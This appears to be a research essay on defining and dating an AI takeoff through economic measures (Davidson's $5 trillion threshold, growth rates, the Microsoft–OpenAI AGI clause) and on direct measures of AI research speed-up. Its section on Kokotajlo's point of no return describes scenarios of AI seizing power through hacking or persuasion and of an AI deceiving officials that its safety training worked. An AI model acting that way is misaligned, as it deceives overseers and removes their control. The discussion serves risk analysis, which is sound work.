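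Weighting tasks by their pay in 2020 is debatable. A reviewer suggests in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson try weights from 2000 or 2010, because tasks such as translation have lost value as machines have come to do them cheaply and reliably. The reviewer also criticises Davidson's report for defining takeoff and its startpoint differently in different sections.

Davidson also proposes measuring how long AI takes to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it tenfold. Both multiples measure AI's counterfactual contribution, relative to what people would produce without any AI developed after 2020. He doesn't divide the output between people and AI, because each makes the other more productive. For example, if output were the number of people multiplied by the number of AI systems, neither would produce anything alone.

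### The $5 trillion startpoint

In defining impact takeoff, Davidson counts AI's economic impact as significant once it is adding about $5 trillion a year to global GDP. In a footnote on measuring the length of a takeoff, he offers the same amount as a concrete starting point. He doesn't derive the figure there, and he calls the start and end points of such measures "pretty arbitrary".

He uses a rough method to convert AI's dollar contribution into a share of tasks automated. World GDP was about $100 trillion when he wrote, and workers received about half of it. If AI automated 20% of their work, it would add about $10 trillion a year. The $5 trillion threshold therefore corresponds to automating 10% of tasks, or about 8% at the IMF's projected output for 2026. The method overstates AI's contribution by treating all paid work as cognitive, but understates it by assuming that AI would do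 no more of each task than people did.

On this conversion, $5 trillion is half as demanding as Davidson's 20% startpoint, but AI could still reach $5 trillion later, because that threshold depends on what AI actually adds to output, while the startpoint depends on what AI could readily automate. If AI became able to automate 20% of tasks but firms were slow to adopt it, AI might add only $2 trillion a year at first.

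### Crediting the growth to AI

World output includes much that has nothing to do with AI, so Davidson needs a reason to treat faster growth as a measure of AI's impact. He expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical advances in biotechnology. If growth accelerates and no other convincing cause is apparent, he thinks it reasonable to credit AI with the vast majority of the acceleration.

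This reasoning works by elimination, so the acceleration has to be much larger than other causes could produce. If growth rises from 3% to 20%, then even if recovery from a recession and statistical errors account for three of the 17 added percentage points, AI accounts for the other 14, or more than 80% of the increase. If growth rises from 3% to 3.5%, those same influences could be several times larger than the increase, so AI might have contributed two points, half a point or nothing.

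The earlier calculation for productivity statistics shows the same contrast. Confirming a rise of half a point could take decades, but a rise of 17 points would stand out in the first year.

Growth of 5% is an intermediate case. By Davidson's figures, world growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974, both long before modern AI. If growth passed 5% again, an observer might therefore be unsure whether AI was responsible, and might date the start of takeoff only after growth had risen much further.

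Davidson's premise gives little help with the $5 trillion threshold, because AI could reach it while adding less than one percentage point a year to growth. Someone would still have to estimate what output would have been without AI.

Growth also accelerated for centuries without AI, which is a reason to question the premise. Roodman explains in an essay for Open Philanthropy that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and may therefore double faster. But projecting such acceleration forward can go badly wrong. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and predicted, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. World output has also taken longer to double since 1977 than it did in the 15 years before, which supports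 Davidson's view that growth won't take off again by itself.

### What each definition requires

| Definition | What to measure | Separate AI from other causes? | Can observers date it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow takeoff | real world output | no | only after output has doubled |
| Cotra's transformative AI | growth if people used AI wherever profitable | yes | only by estimating the effect of unused AI |
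| Ratio of doubling times | real world output | not if the acceleration is large | only after two doublings |
| Growth from 5% to 20% | growth of real world output | at 5%, but hardly at 20% | the end within about a year, the start perhaps much later |
| AI able to automate 20% to 100% of tasks | AI's abilities, computing power and pay in 2020 | no | roughly, by testing AI on many kinds of work |
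| AI adding $5 trillion a year | actual output and output without AI | yes | only as an estimate |

Davidson acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the share of tasks straightforwardly. He is more confident in forecasts of AI's capabilities than of its impact, because forecasting impact also requires assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and how much work it takes to put AI to use. GDP is easier to measure, but he warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo has made the same criticism of GDP measures in general.

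## Whether a dollar threshold can mark the start of takeoff

Anyone who wants to date a takeoff by Davidson's threshold of $5 trillion a year has to accept four premises:

1. Economists can measure the value that AI adds.
2. That value rises as AI becomes more significant.
3. An ordinary technology would stay below $5 trillion, so that crossing it marks the start of a transition.
4. People can recognise the crossing soon enough to make use of it.

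### Five trillion dollars by each measure

How close AI is to the threshold depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Latest figure | Growth needed to reach $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | 100-fold |
| Surplus to American users, July 2026 | $183 billion | 27-fold |
| American AI GDP in current dollars, 2025 | $251 billion | 20-fold |
| American AI GDP in 2023 dollars, 2025 | $31.2 trillion | already past it |
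| AI's effect on American output, from productivity estimates | $80 billion to $500 billion | 10-fold to 60-fold |

The low end of the last row comes from putting Korinek and colleagues' inputs into the task formula. The high end assumes that the San Francisco Fed economists' upper estimate of half a percentage point a year applied for three years, which would leave American output about 1.5% higher. If AI had raised output by 1.5% everywhere, the gain would be $1.9 trillion a year. That is still well under half the threshold, and poorer countries have probably gained less.

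All these figures except OpenAI's revenue are for the United States, while Davidson's $5 trillion threshold is for the world. This mismatch makes AI look further from the threshold than it is, but probably not by a factor of 20.

Korinek and McKelvey's series shows how much the choice of prices matters. In current dollars, American AI GDP grew 2.45-fold in 2025. At that rate, the time it would take to reach $5 trillion is

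ln(5,000 / 250.7) / ln(2.45) ≈ 3.3 years

Counting from the middle of 2025, AI GDP would pass $5 trillion at an annual rate in late 2028. The same calculation with quality-adjusted figures gives very different dates:

| Prices used | Growth per year | AI GDP passes $5 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 dollars | 27.6-fold | around the end of 2024 |
| 2025 dollars | 27.6-fold | around the middle of 2026 |
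| Current dollars | 2.45-fold | late 2028 |

These dates are arithmetic, not forecasts, and Korinek and McKelvey do not give them. All three describe the same AI sector, yet they are up to four years apart. The earliest is the easiest to dismiss because it values today's AI at prices that hardly anyone would have paid. The latest is more sensible but assumes that spending keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. If AI GDP only doubled each year, it would reach the threshold in 4.3 years instead of 3.3. At the faster rate, the world total would cross the threshold about nine months before the American total if the American AI sector is half of the world's.

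Even in current dollars, AI GDP is a doubtful proxy for what Davidson's threshold is meant to measure. Training, which is part of the cost of creating AI, made up 44% of AI GDP in 2025. A measure that fits his threshold would have to estimate what output would be without AI, and the best-known estimates of that kind differ by a factor of ten. So the first premise is true of revenue, roughly true of the AI sector's value added, and not yet true of AI's counterfactual contribution.

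### Higher output or faster growth

Whether AI is "adding $5 trillion a year" can depend on whether the phrase refers to the level of output or to its annual growth. Suppose AI's contribution either rises by a steady $1 trillion a year or starts at $0.5 trillion and doubles every year:

| Trillions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise: contribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
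| Steady rise: increase on the year before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling: contribution | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Doubling: increase on the year before | | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Both contributions have reached $5 trillion by year 5, so the level reading can't distinguish between them. Under the growth reading, the doubling technology meets the threshold in year 6 and the steady one never does. The growth reading is therefore a much better way to distinguish a takeoff from ordinary progress.

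Davidson almost certainly means the level, though. He calls the amount AI's "value-add" to GDP and gives it alongside a proposed starting point of 5% world growth. World output was about $100 trillion when he wrote, so if AI added an extra $5 trillion every year on top of normal growth of 3%, the world economy would grow by about 8%. That would be an odd alternative to 5%, because it would be reached only well into the takeoff.

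### Significant AI that adds little

The second premise fails most clearly when AI becomes cheap. Suppose AI does 100 billion hours of office work a year, about as much as 50 million full-time workers, and employers now pay $50 an hour for that work. If the workers it replaces find equally productive jobs, world output rises by up to $5 trillion. Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a human brain costs about $10 an hour (ten chips rented at $1 an hour each). If competition pushes the price of the work down to that level, AI companies receive only $1 trillion, and their value added is even less. A threshold based on AI companies' sales would miss four-fifths of the gain, while one based on AI's counterfactual contribution could count all of it.

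Korinek and McKelvey compare the AI sector to a country whose exports grow so much that their price collapses, which the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. In 2025, the quantity of inference rose 39-fold while its price fell 16-fold. If the price had also fallen 39-fold, revenue would not have grown. They also think this pattern could reverse abruptly once AI competes directly with human labour, so AI GDP might stay far below $5 trillion for years and then quickly exceed it.

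A laboratory could also use its best AI only internally. If it spends $10 billion on computing for a system that does its research, the AI GDP method records about $10 billion of investment, whether the system is useless or as productive as thousands of scientists. Companies do plan for AI they don't sell. A 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had separate terms for research methods, including "models intended for internal deployment or research only", according to OpenAI (2025).

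Some effects of AI also have little to do with output. Davidson mentions that AI weaker than AGI could change the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Governments would care a great deal about that, but successful attacks would tend to lower GDP. He suggests one could measure takeoff separately for military power or the most advanced technology, from when AI makes a significant difference in that field to when abilities in it rise sharply. He has not worked out how to quantify either.

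Physical limits weaken the connection further. In the growth model that Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay the same, because thinking can't replace the materials in a house. Going from 100 billion AGIs to 1 trillion might therefore increase output by much less than a factor of two. These limits matter more near the end of a takeoff than at the $5 trillion threshold, where AI would add only about 4% to world output.

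### Ordinary technologies that add a lot

A contribution of 4% is modest for an important technology. At the growth rate projected for 2026, an economy made 4% larger by AI is about a year and a half ahead of where it would otherwise be. Fogel's estimate for American railways was similar. Few people would call a year and a half of ordinary growth the start of a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

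Electricity is an even clearer counterexample. Most of the modern economy depends on it, so its counterfactual contribution must be far above $5 trillion a year, but it isn't causing a takeoff now. No technology could have passed the threshold when factories were first adopting electricity and it was changing the economy, because the whole world economy was smaller than $5 trillion a year. Davidson's historical table implies that world output doubled five times between 1913 and 2019, which puts output in 1913 at perhaps $3 trillion to $4 trillion in today's money.

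The same problem has already affected Davidson's $5 trillion threshold, which was 5% of world output when he proposed it. Today, 5% would be $6.3 trillion. Part of the increase is due to inflation, which reduces the real value of a threshold set in current dollars even if the economy doesn't grow.

Spending on building AI could also push its contribution over the threshold only temporarily. Suppose building data centres and training models adds $4 trillion a year to world output and using AI adds $1 trillion, so that together they reach $5 trillion. If investors then lose confidence and stop building, the contribution falls to about $1 trillion, and someone has to decide whether the takeoff has ended, paused or never started.

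Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, considered such a boom likely in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025). He recalled how much money people had lost building railways and predicted that companies and countries would build too many data centres. But he also looked forward to leasing the surplus capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028. If he is right, a crash in building could speed up the use of AI, and crossing the dollar threshold would have been a premature sign of takeoff but not an entirely false one. The crossing would still be a poor starting date, because construction spending is such a weak indicator of what AI can do.

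### How much the exact amount matters

The importance of the exact amount depends on how fast AI's contribution is growing. Replacing one threshold with another changes the crossing date by

ln(new threshold / old threshold) / ln(annual growth factor)

years. If AI's contribution grows 2.45-fold a year, as AI GDP did in 2025, raising the threshold from $5 trillion to $10 trillion delays the crossing by about nine months. If the contribution grows by 20% a year, the delay is 3.8 years. So the choice of amount matters least when growth is very fast, which is when people would most want to date a takeoff. This is a real point in favour of Davidson's proposal.

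The formula also shows how measurement errors affect the date. If AI's contribution grows 2.45-fold a year, a tenfold difference between estimates of it, like the one between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, shifts the date by 2.6 years. If it grows 20% a year, the shift is 12.6 years. Even 2.6 years is most of the three years that Davidson gives as his median estimate for a capabilities takeoff, so observers using different estimates could disagree about whether takeoff had begun until it was nearly over. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, and delays in publishing the data would make it worse.

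### The $100 billion test for AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a dollar threshold in a contract. For years, their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The companies therefore needed a definition of AGI that could settle a dispute worth billions of dollars.

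The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI, with no profit threshold, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The $100 billion figure comes from a December 2024 report by The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had given to investors about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

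The common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit" omits important parts of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement also required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The wording that Willison quotes required the ability to generate the profits, which OpenAI might have claimed to have long before it earned them. The $100 billion is also a cumulative total, though Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that it was annual, while acknowledging that the original article was inaccessible. A company that made $10 billion in profit every year would reach the total in ten years without ever making $100 billion in a single year.

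The dollar amount in the profit test probably came from the investors' contracts, not from a theory of when AI becomes important. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, the profit test would presumably have been much lower for the same AI.

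Profit is also a poor sign of AGI. A company with little competition could earn $100 billion from a useful but limited product. Several companies with AGI might compete so hard that none of them earned much.

There was also trouble over who would decide when AGI had been reached. Originally, OpenAI alone could declare it, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). The October 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

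Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's announcement describes them as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI (2026) presented the new terms as more predictable. That makes sense, because an accountant can check a date and a payment cap without deciding what counts as AGI.

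### Nadella's 10% growth

In the same interview, Nadella said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce that they had reached AGI. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. If people were going to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, he thought, it should produce similar growth. He also thought the main winners would be the industries that use AI.

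He was not consistent about the number. Just before settling on 10% for the world, he mentioned 10%, 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. He also put growth in the developed world at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but American growth of 2.2% in 2025 was already adjusted for inflation. Whether his benchmark is adjusted matters because the IMF's projections imply that world output will grow by almost 7% in 2026 in current dollars. A burst of inflation or a weaker dollar could push that to 10% without any help from AI.

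If Nadella means real growth, his benchmark would be very hard to reach through ordinary growth. At 10% a year, output doubles in a little over seven years, while the shortest doubling time in Davidson's historical table is 15 years. Neither electricity nor computers brought world growth close to 10%. As with Davidson's 20%, an observer would not need a precise estimate of what output would have been without AI.

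But 10% growth would come well after the start of takeoff. If the growth rate doubled every three years, it would reach 10% three years after Davidson's starting point of 5% and three years before his endpoint of 20%. A 10% benchmark might suit Nadella's purpose of judging whether AI had lived up to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to prefer a demanding benchmark, because at the time of the interview OpenAI could still declare AGI by itself and put Microsoft's rights at risk.

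Patel replied that 10% growth in a $100 trillion economy would add $10 trillion a year. That is twice Davidson's $5 trillion, but it includes the growth of about 3% that would have happened anyway. If AI caused the other seven points, its contribution would pass $5 trillion within the first year.

### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to replace $5 trillion with a share of world output, such as 4%. The threshold then rises with prices and with the economy. A growth condition, such as AI adding two percentage points a year to world growth, would exclude technologies that have finished spreading. A minimum duration, such as three years, would exclude most booms. The table shows how each would handle the difficult cases:

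| Threshold | Inflation and economic growth | Spending boom that ends | Electricity today | AI kept in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | make it easier to pass | false alarm | false alarm | missed |
| 4% of world output | no effect | false alarm | false alarm | missed |
| 2 points of growth | no effect | false alarm | no alarm | missed |
| $5 trillion for three years | make it easier to pass | usually no alarm | false alarm | missed |
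| 2 points of growth for three years | no effect | usually no alarm | no alarm | missed |

A threshold set as a share of output is clearly better than a fixed sum, but it doesn't rule out electricity. The growth condition can, if the required rise is large enough. Electrification coincided with a rise of 1.3 points in European productivity growth, so a one-point threshold might have counted it as a takeoff, while a two-point threshold would not have.

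If AI raises annual growth by two percentage points for three years, output ends up about 6% higher than it would otherwise be, or $7.7 trillion at 2026 levels. The combined condition therefore makes a separate $5 trillion threshold unnecessary. Its main disadvantage is the three-year wait, which is as long as Davidson's median for an entire capabilities takeoff. But some delay is unavoidable, because confirming a two-point rise takes two to six years by the earlier calculation for American productivity.

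The three-year wait matters less to historians than to people who want a warning. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Economists still find the committee's dates useful, but a company deciding in early 2008 whether to hire could not have used that date. A takeoff could be dated the same way, with its start set at the beginning of the three years once they were over.

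None of the fixes in the table would detect AI that stays in a laboratory. A growth condition would also be met too late if, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests, AI has no major economic effect until it is almost transformative. Catching these cases requires testing what AI can do as well as measuring what it adds to output.

### What a definition must specify

With the repairs included, a definition might read:

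> Takeoff starts in the first of three consecutive years in which the use of AI developed since 2020 adds at least two percentage points to the growth of real gross world product, measured at market exchange rates, compared with a world without that AI.

"Use" excludes building data centres and training models, so a construction boom can't satisfy the definition. The 2020 baseline, which Davidson also uses, keeps web search and older fraud detection from counting as AI's contribution. "Real" and "at market exchange rates" specify how to add up output across years and countries. Comparing the world with one without AI excludes recovery from a war or recession, but makes the definition harder to apply than Nadella's.

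The definition would still need rules for who makes the estimate, which data and methods they use, and whether later revisions to GDP can change the date. The dispute over who could declare AGI shows why these rules should be settled before anyone stands to gain from the answer.

The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Korinek and McKelvey worry that finance ministries, which rely on wage taxes, could lose revenue if AI replaces workers. They argue that a ministry making ten-year projections needs to track the AI sector's productive capacity as well as its revenue. A threshold that requires three years of faster growth would be far too slow for that purpose. It could work for dating a takeoff afterwards, and by that standard takeoff had not begun by late 2026. Even the San Francisco Fed's upper estimate of AI's effect on American productivity growth was a quarter of the two percentage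 points required.

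## Whether economic measures register AI too late

Dating a takeoff years afterwards doesn't help anyone who wants to influence it. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose control of AI before world output began to accelerate. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

### The point of no return

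Kokotajlo's concern is the point of no return, the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It may come well before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it. (He expects a gradual loss of influence, and uses a single day for simplicity.)

Kokotajlo argues that both faster growth and a point of no return would result from what AI can do. He thinks nothing else, such as fusion power, is likely to accelerate growth within twenty years. But different AI abilities could cause the two, after different delays, so anyone who treats growth as a warning has to explain why they should arrive together. He thinks growth could accelerate years before the point of no return, or years after.

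Economic growth might accelerate only after AI has shifted political power, partly because of cost. AI can replace ordinary workers across the economy only once it is cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant adviser. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0003% of world output. Growth might also lag because accelerating the world economy takes new products, new factories and victories over established firms, while power can change hands faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

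An AI with dangerous aims might achieve them without conquering anything, by convincing powerful people that its safety training had worked and that the critics were too cautious. Many respected people would already be saying this. A company or government that dismissed the risks could also use an AI with no aims of its own to win the same argument.

In Kokotajlo's other scenarios, rival states keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it, or persuasive AI damages public debate so badly that people can no longer deal with the problem. Someone might also use AI to cause a catastrophe directly, or research tools might improve so fast that a dangerous system arrives while the economy is still absorbing much older systems.

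He also cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone who waited for faster growth would have noticed European dominance about 150 years after it had become very hard to reverse.

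In the comments, a reader objected that by 1700 growth was already extraordinary in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, then by 0.39% a year until 1700. World population grew by only 0.09% and 0.18% a year over the same periods. These figures are for population, but before industrialisation more people mostly meant more output. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries are a better guide than the world total, and that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought. He still held that the point of no return had passed by 1700.

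Christiano, whose doubling test Kokotajlo was criticising, wasn't persuaded either. He expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so that each generation of AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether firms can put a new system to work faster than laboratories can replace it with a dangerous one. If they can, economic growth gives some warning.

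A further objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do that many could well be capable of at least one of his scenarios. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, by contrast, Davidson thinks an AI would have to do nearly every task in some broad field, such as hacking or AI research, to seize power. He guesses that such an AI could do more than 70% of all cognitive tasks. If so, AI would pass his 20% startpoint well before it could seize power. But the startpoint concerns what AI could do, and output would reflect that only if firms had adopted the AI by then.

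Kokotajlo thinks growth can also be a misleading measure of a takeoff's speed. In one example, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. Almost no employer would pay that, though running it continuously for a year would cost only $88 million. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but its cost and a shortage of computing power keep economic growth gradual. World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test.

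### Delay and decoupling

People who say that GDP misses AI's progress may mean that adoption takes time, or that a shortage of physical inputs limits what extra thinking can produce. Waiting for later GDP figures helps only if the problem is slow adoption.

Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and takes three years to affect output. Output then reflects systems with an eighth of the capability of the newest ones. Three years is also Davidson's median for an entire capabilities takeoff, so the start of such a takeoff would show up in output only as the takeoff ended. The J-curve described earlier would lengthen the delay. Still, economists could correct for the delay if they knew how long it was.

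With decoupling, AI's capability could keep multiplying while output hardly moved. This is the reason for the fourfold limit in Davidson's growth model. A simplified version with two inputs, in which physical capital and technology stay fixed, shows how such a limit arises. Let k be capital's share of income, x the factor by which cognitive labour increases, and σ the elasticity of substitution between capital and cognitive labour. Output then rises by a factor of

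(k + (1 − k)·x^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on x is negative, so the term containing x shrinks towards zero as cognitive labour grows. The whole expression then approaches k^(σ/(σ−1)). Davidson assumes that capital does half of the economy's tasks. If k is 0.5 and σ is two-thirds, the limit is 0.5^(−2), which is 4.

| Cognitive labour multiplied by | Output multiplied by |
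|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 3.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.76 |
| no limit | 4.00 |

Increasing cognitive labour from 100 to 1,000 times today's level would raise output by only 14%, so in output statistics, such a large gain in AI capability would look like a few years of good growth.

The limit is very sensitive to σ, though. It falls to a factor of 2 if σ is 0.5 and rises to 512 if σ is 0.9. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in general, which would put the limit between 1.6 and 2. Holding capital and technology fixed is also artificial, because people would use cheap cognitive labour to design better machines and build more of them. Davidson's model allows output to rise further once they do.

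Decoupling would not keep AI's contribution to output below $5 trillion a year, because in the formula 8% more cognitive labour raises output by the required 4%. Early in a takeoff, slow adoption is a better reason than decoupling to distrust GDP.

### What free software would be worth

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to individual tasks. In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. They call the tasks that hold production back "weak links".

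Software makes a good test case. It accounts for about 2% of US spending, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks how much the economy would grow if AI made all of it free. If σ is 0.5 and the inputs to all other tasks stay the same, unlimited output of tasks with a share s of GDP multiplies total output by

1 / (1 − s)

For software this is 1/0.98, so even an infinite improvement would make the country only about 2% richer. Moving the programmers and computers that now produce software to other work would add only roughly another 2%.

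Under the same formula, unlimited output in half of the economy would double total output. In 90% of the economy it would multiply output by 10, and in 99% by 100. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so growth could stay modest until AI had taken over almost all of them.

Jones and Tonetti find some support for this in American history. They estimate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to determine which tasks had been automated in each period. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe the paper's numbers as preliminary.

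Their projections vary enormously. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Economists might need decades to confirm a change that small, by the earlier calculation for productivity statistics. But if AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, projected incomes become infinite around 2060, so the model is no longer usable by then.

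Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor notes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because automation could come earlier than Jones allows. A literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes a model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks assumptions about weak links are largely why economists expect so much less from AI than the people building it do.

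Weak links also strengthen Kokotajlo's case. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. By the calculation above, the same AI might have added only 2% to 4% to output.

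### The case for keeping GDP

Davidson's point that GDP tends to move with military power has some force, because physical limits apply to armies too. An AI that can't get more steel can't build more tanks or more cars. So a takeover that relied on industrial strength would probably come after growth had sped up. The argument doesn't apply to a takeover through hacking or persuasion, which need little steel.

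AI that isn't yet producing much may still attract a lot of money. Developers have to pay for ever larger training runs, and most of them need customers, or investors who expect customers. Kokotajlo accepts this point and considers the market value of the leading AI projects a significantly better measure than world output. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can rise years before the profits arrive, and interest rates may do something similar. For the same reason, share prices can rise in a bubble. They also barely reflect the risk of disasters after which nobody would collect the profits, and they wouldn't reflect AI that a government kept to itself.

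GDP can also be used to check earlier claims, even if it comes too late to give warning. If laboratories announced that AI had made them far more productive and economic output was no higher ten years later, people would have reason to doubt the announcements. The check is imperfect, because decoupling could also explain flat output. But GDP figures come from national statisticians, who don't sell AI and who publish their methods.

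Kokotajlo judges how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, how worried people are and how many projects are near the frontier. He prefers this vaguer definition to a precise one based on growth rates because these conditions matter more to anyone trying to prevent a disaster. But two observers could easily disagree about whether people were worried enough, so his definition can't supply a date by itself.

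### The speed of AI research

If the danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development, one could measure the speed-up directly. The speed-up is the progress a laboratory makes in a given time divided by the progress it would have made without AI's help. If an advance takes six months with AI and would have taken twelve without it, the speed-up is two. Anthropic uses a sustained twofold speed-up as its criterion.

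According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. The website Globaia describes an outside assessment by METR, dated 5 November 2026, which estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. According to Globaia, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

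Even if the estimate is right, the faster progress may have causes other than AI. A laboratory that hires more researchers and buys more chips should also progress faster. Part of the assessment's evidence is a trend in benchmark scores, which would reflect all of these causes. To isolate AI's effect, METR would have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, the same kind of counterfactual that makes the $5 trillion threshold hard to apply.

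Asking researchers doesn't settle the question. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in judging such things, which METR's trial with programmers had also shown. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

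### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes a measure that doesn't require a counterfactual. Its R&D Automation Index rates each research task on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

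IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its own July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads also says little about speed. Suppose that each percentage is a share of the time research takes and that the tasks follow one another. If AI did the 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with the other tasks, so the result depends on how much time it saves on each:

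| | AL4 (26%) | AL3 (64%) | Other work (10%) | Research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small savings | 5 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast | no change | 1.6 times as fast |
| Large savings | instant | twice as fast | no change | 2.4 times as fast |

The same index reading is therefore consistent with a speed-up above or below Anthropic's twofold criterion. The calculation is an example of Amdahl's law, the weak-link argument applied to a single process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where people now hold up the work because they can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

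Some alternatives would be easier to audit. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking capital's share of research spending, among other measures. If a laboratory spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, that share is 90%. An accountant could verify it, but it would also rise if the laboratory trained larger models without automating more of its research. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on AI's capabilities more than work on its safety, a difference that a single figure for research speed would hide.

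### Developers' revenue

The AI Futures Project uses AI developers' revenue as a measure of AI progress. Revenue should rise earlier than productivity, because firms start paying for AI before they finish reorganising around it. Unlike benchmark scores, revenue also counts only AI that somebody considers worth buying.

Revenue doesn't measure AI that a developer keeps for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release. If such a model sped up research, the effect might show up in revenue only through a later product.

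| Measure | Latest reading | Who supplies it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
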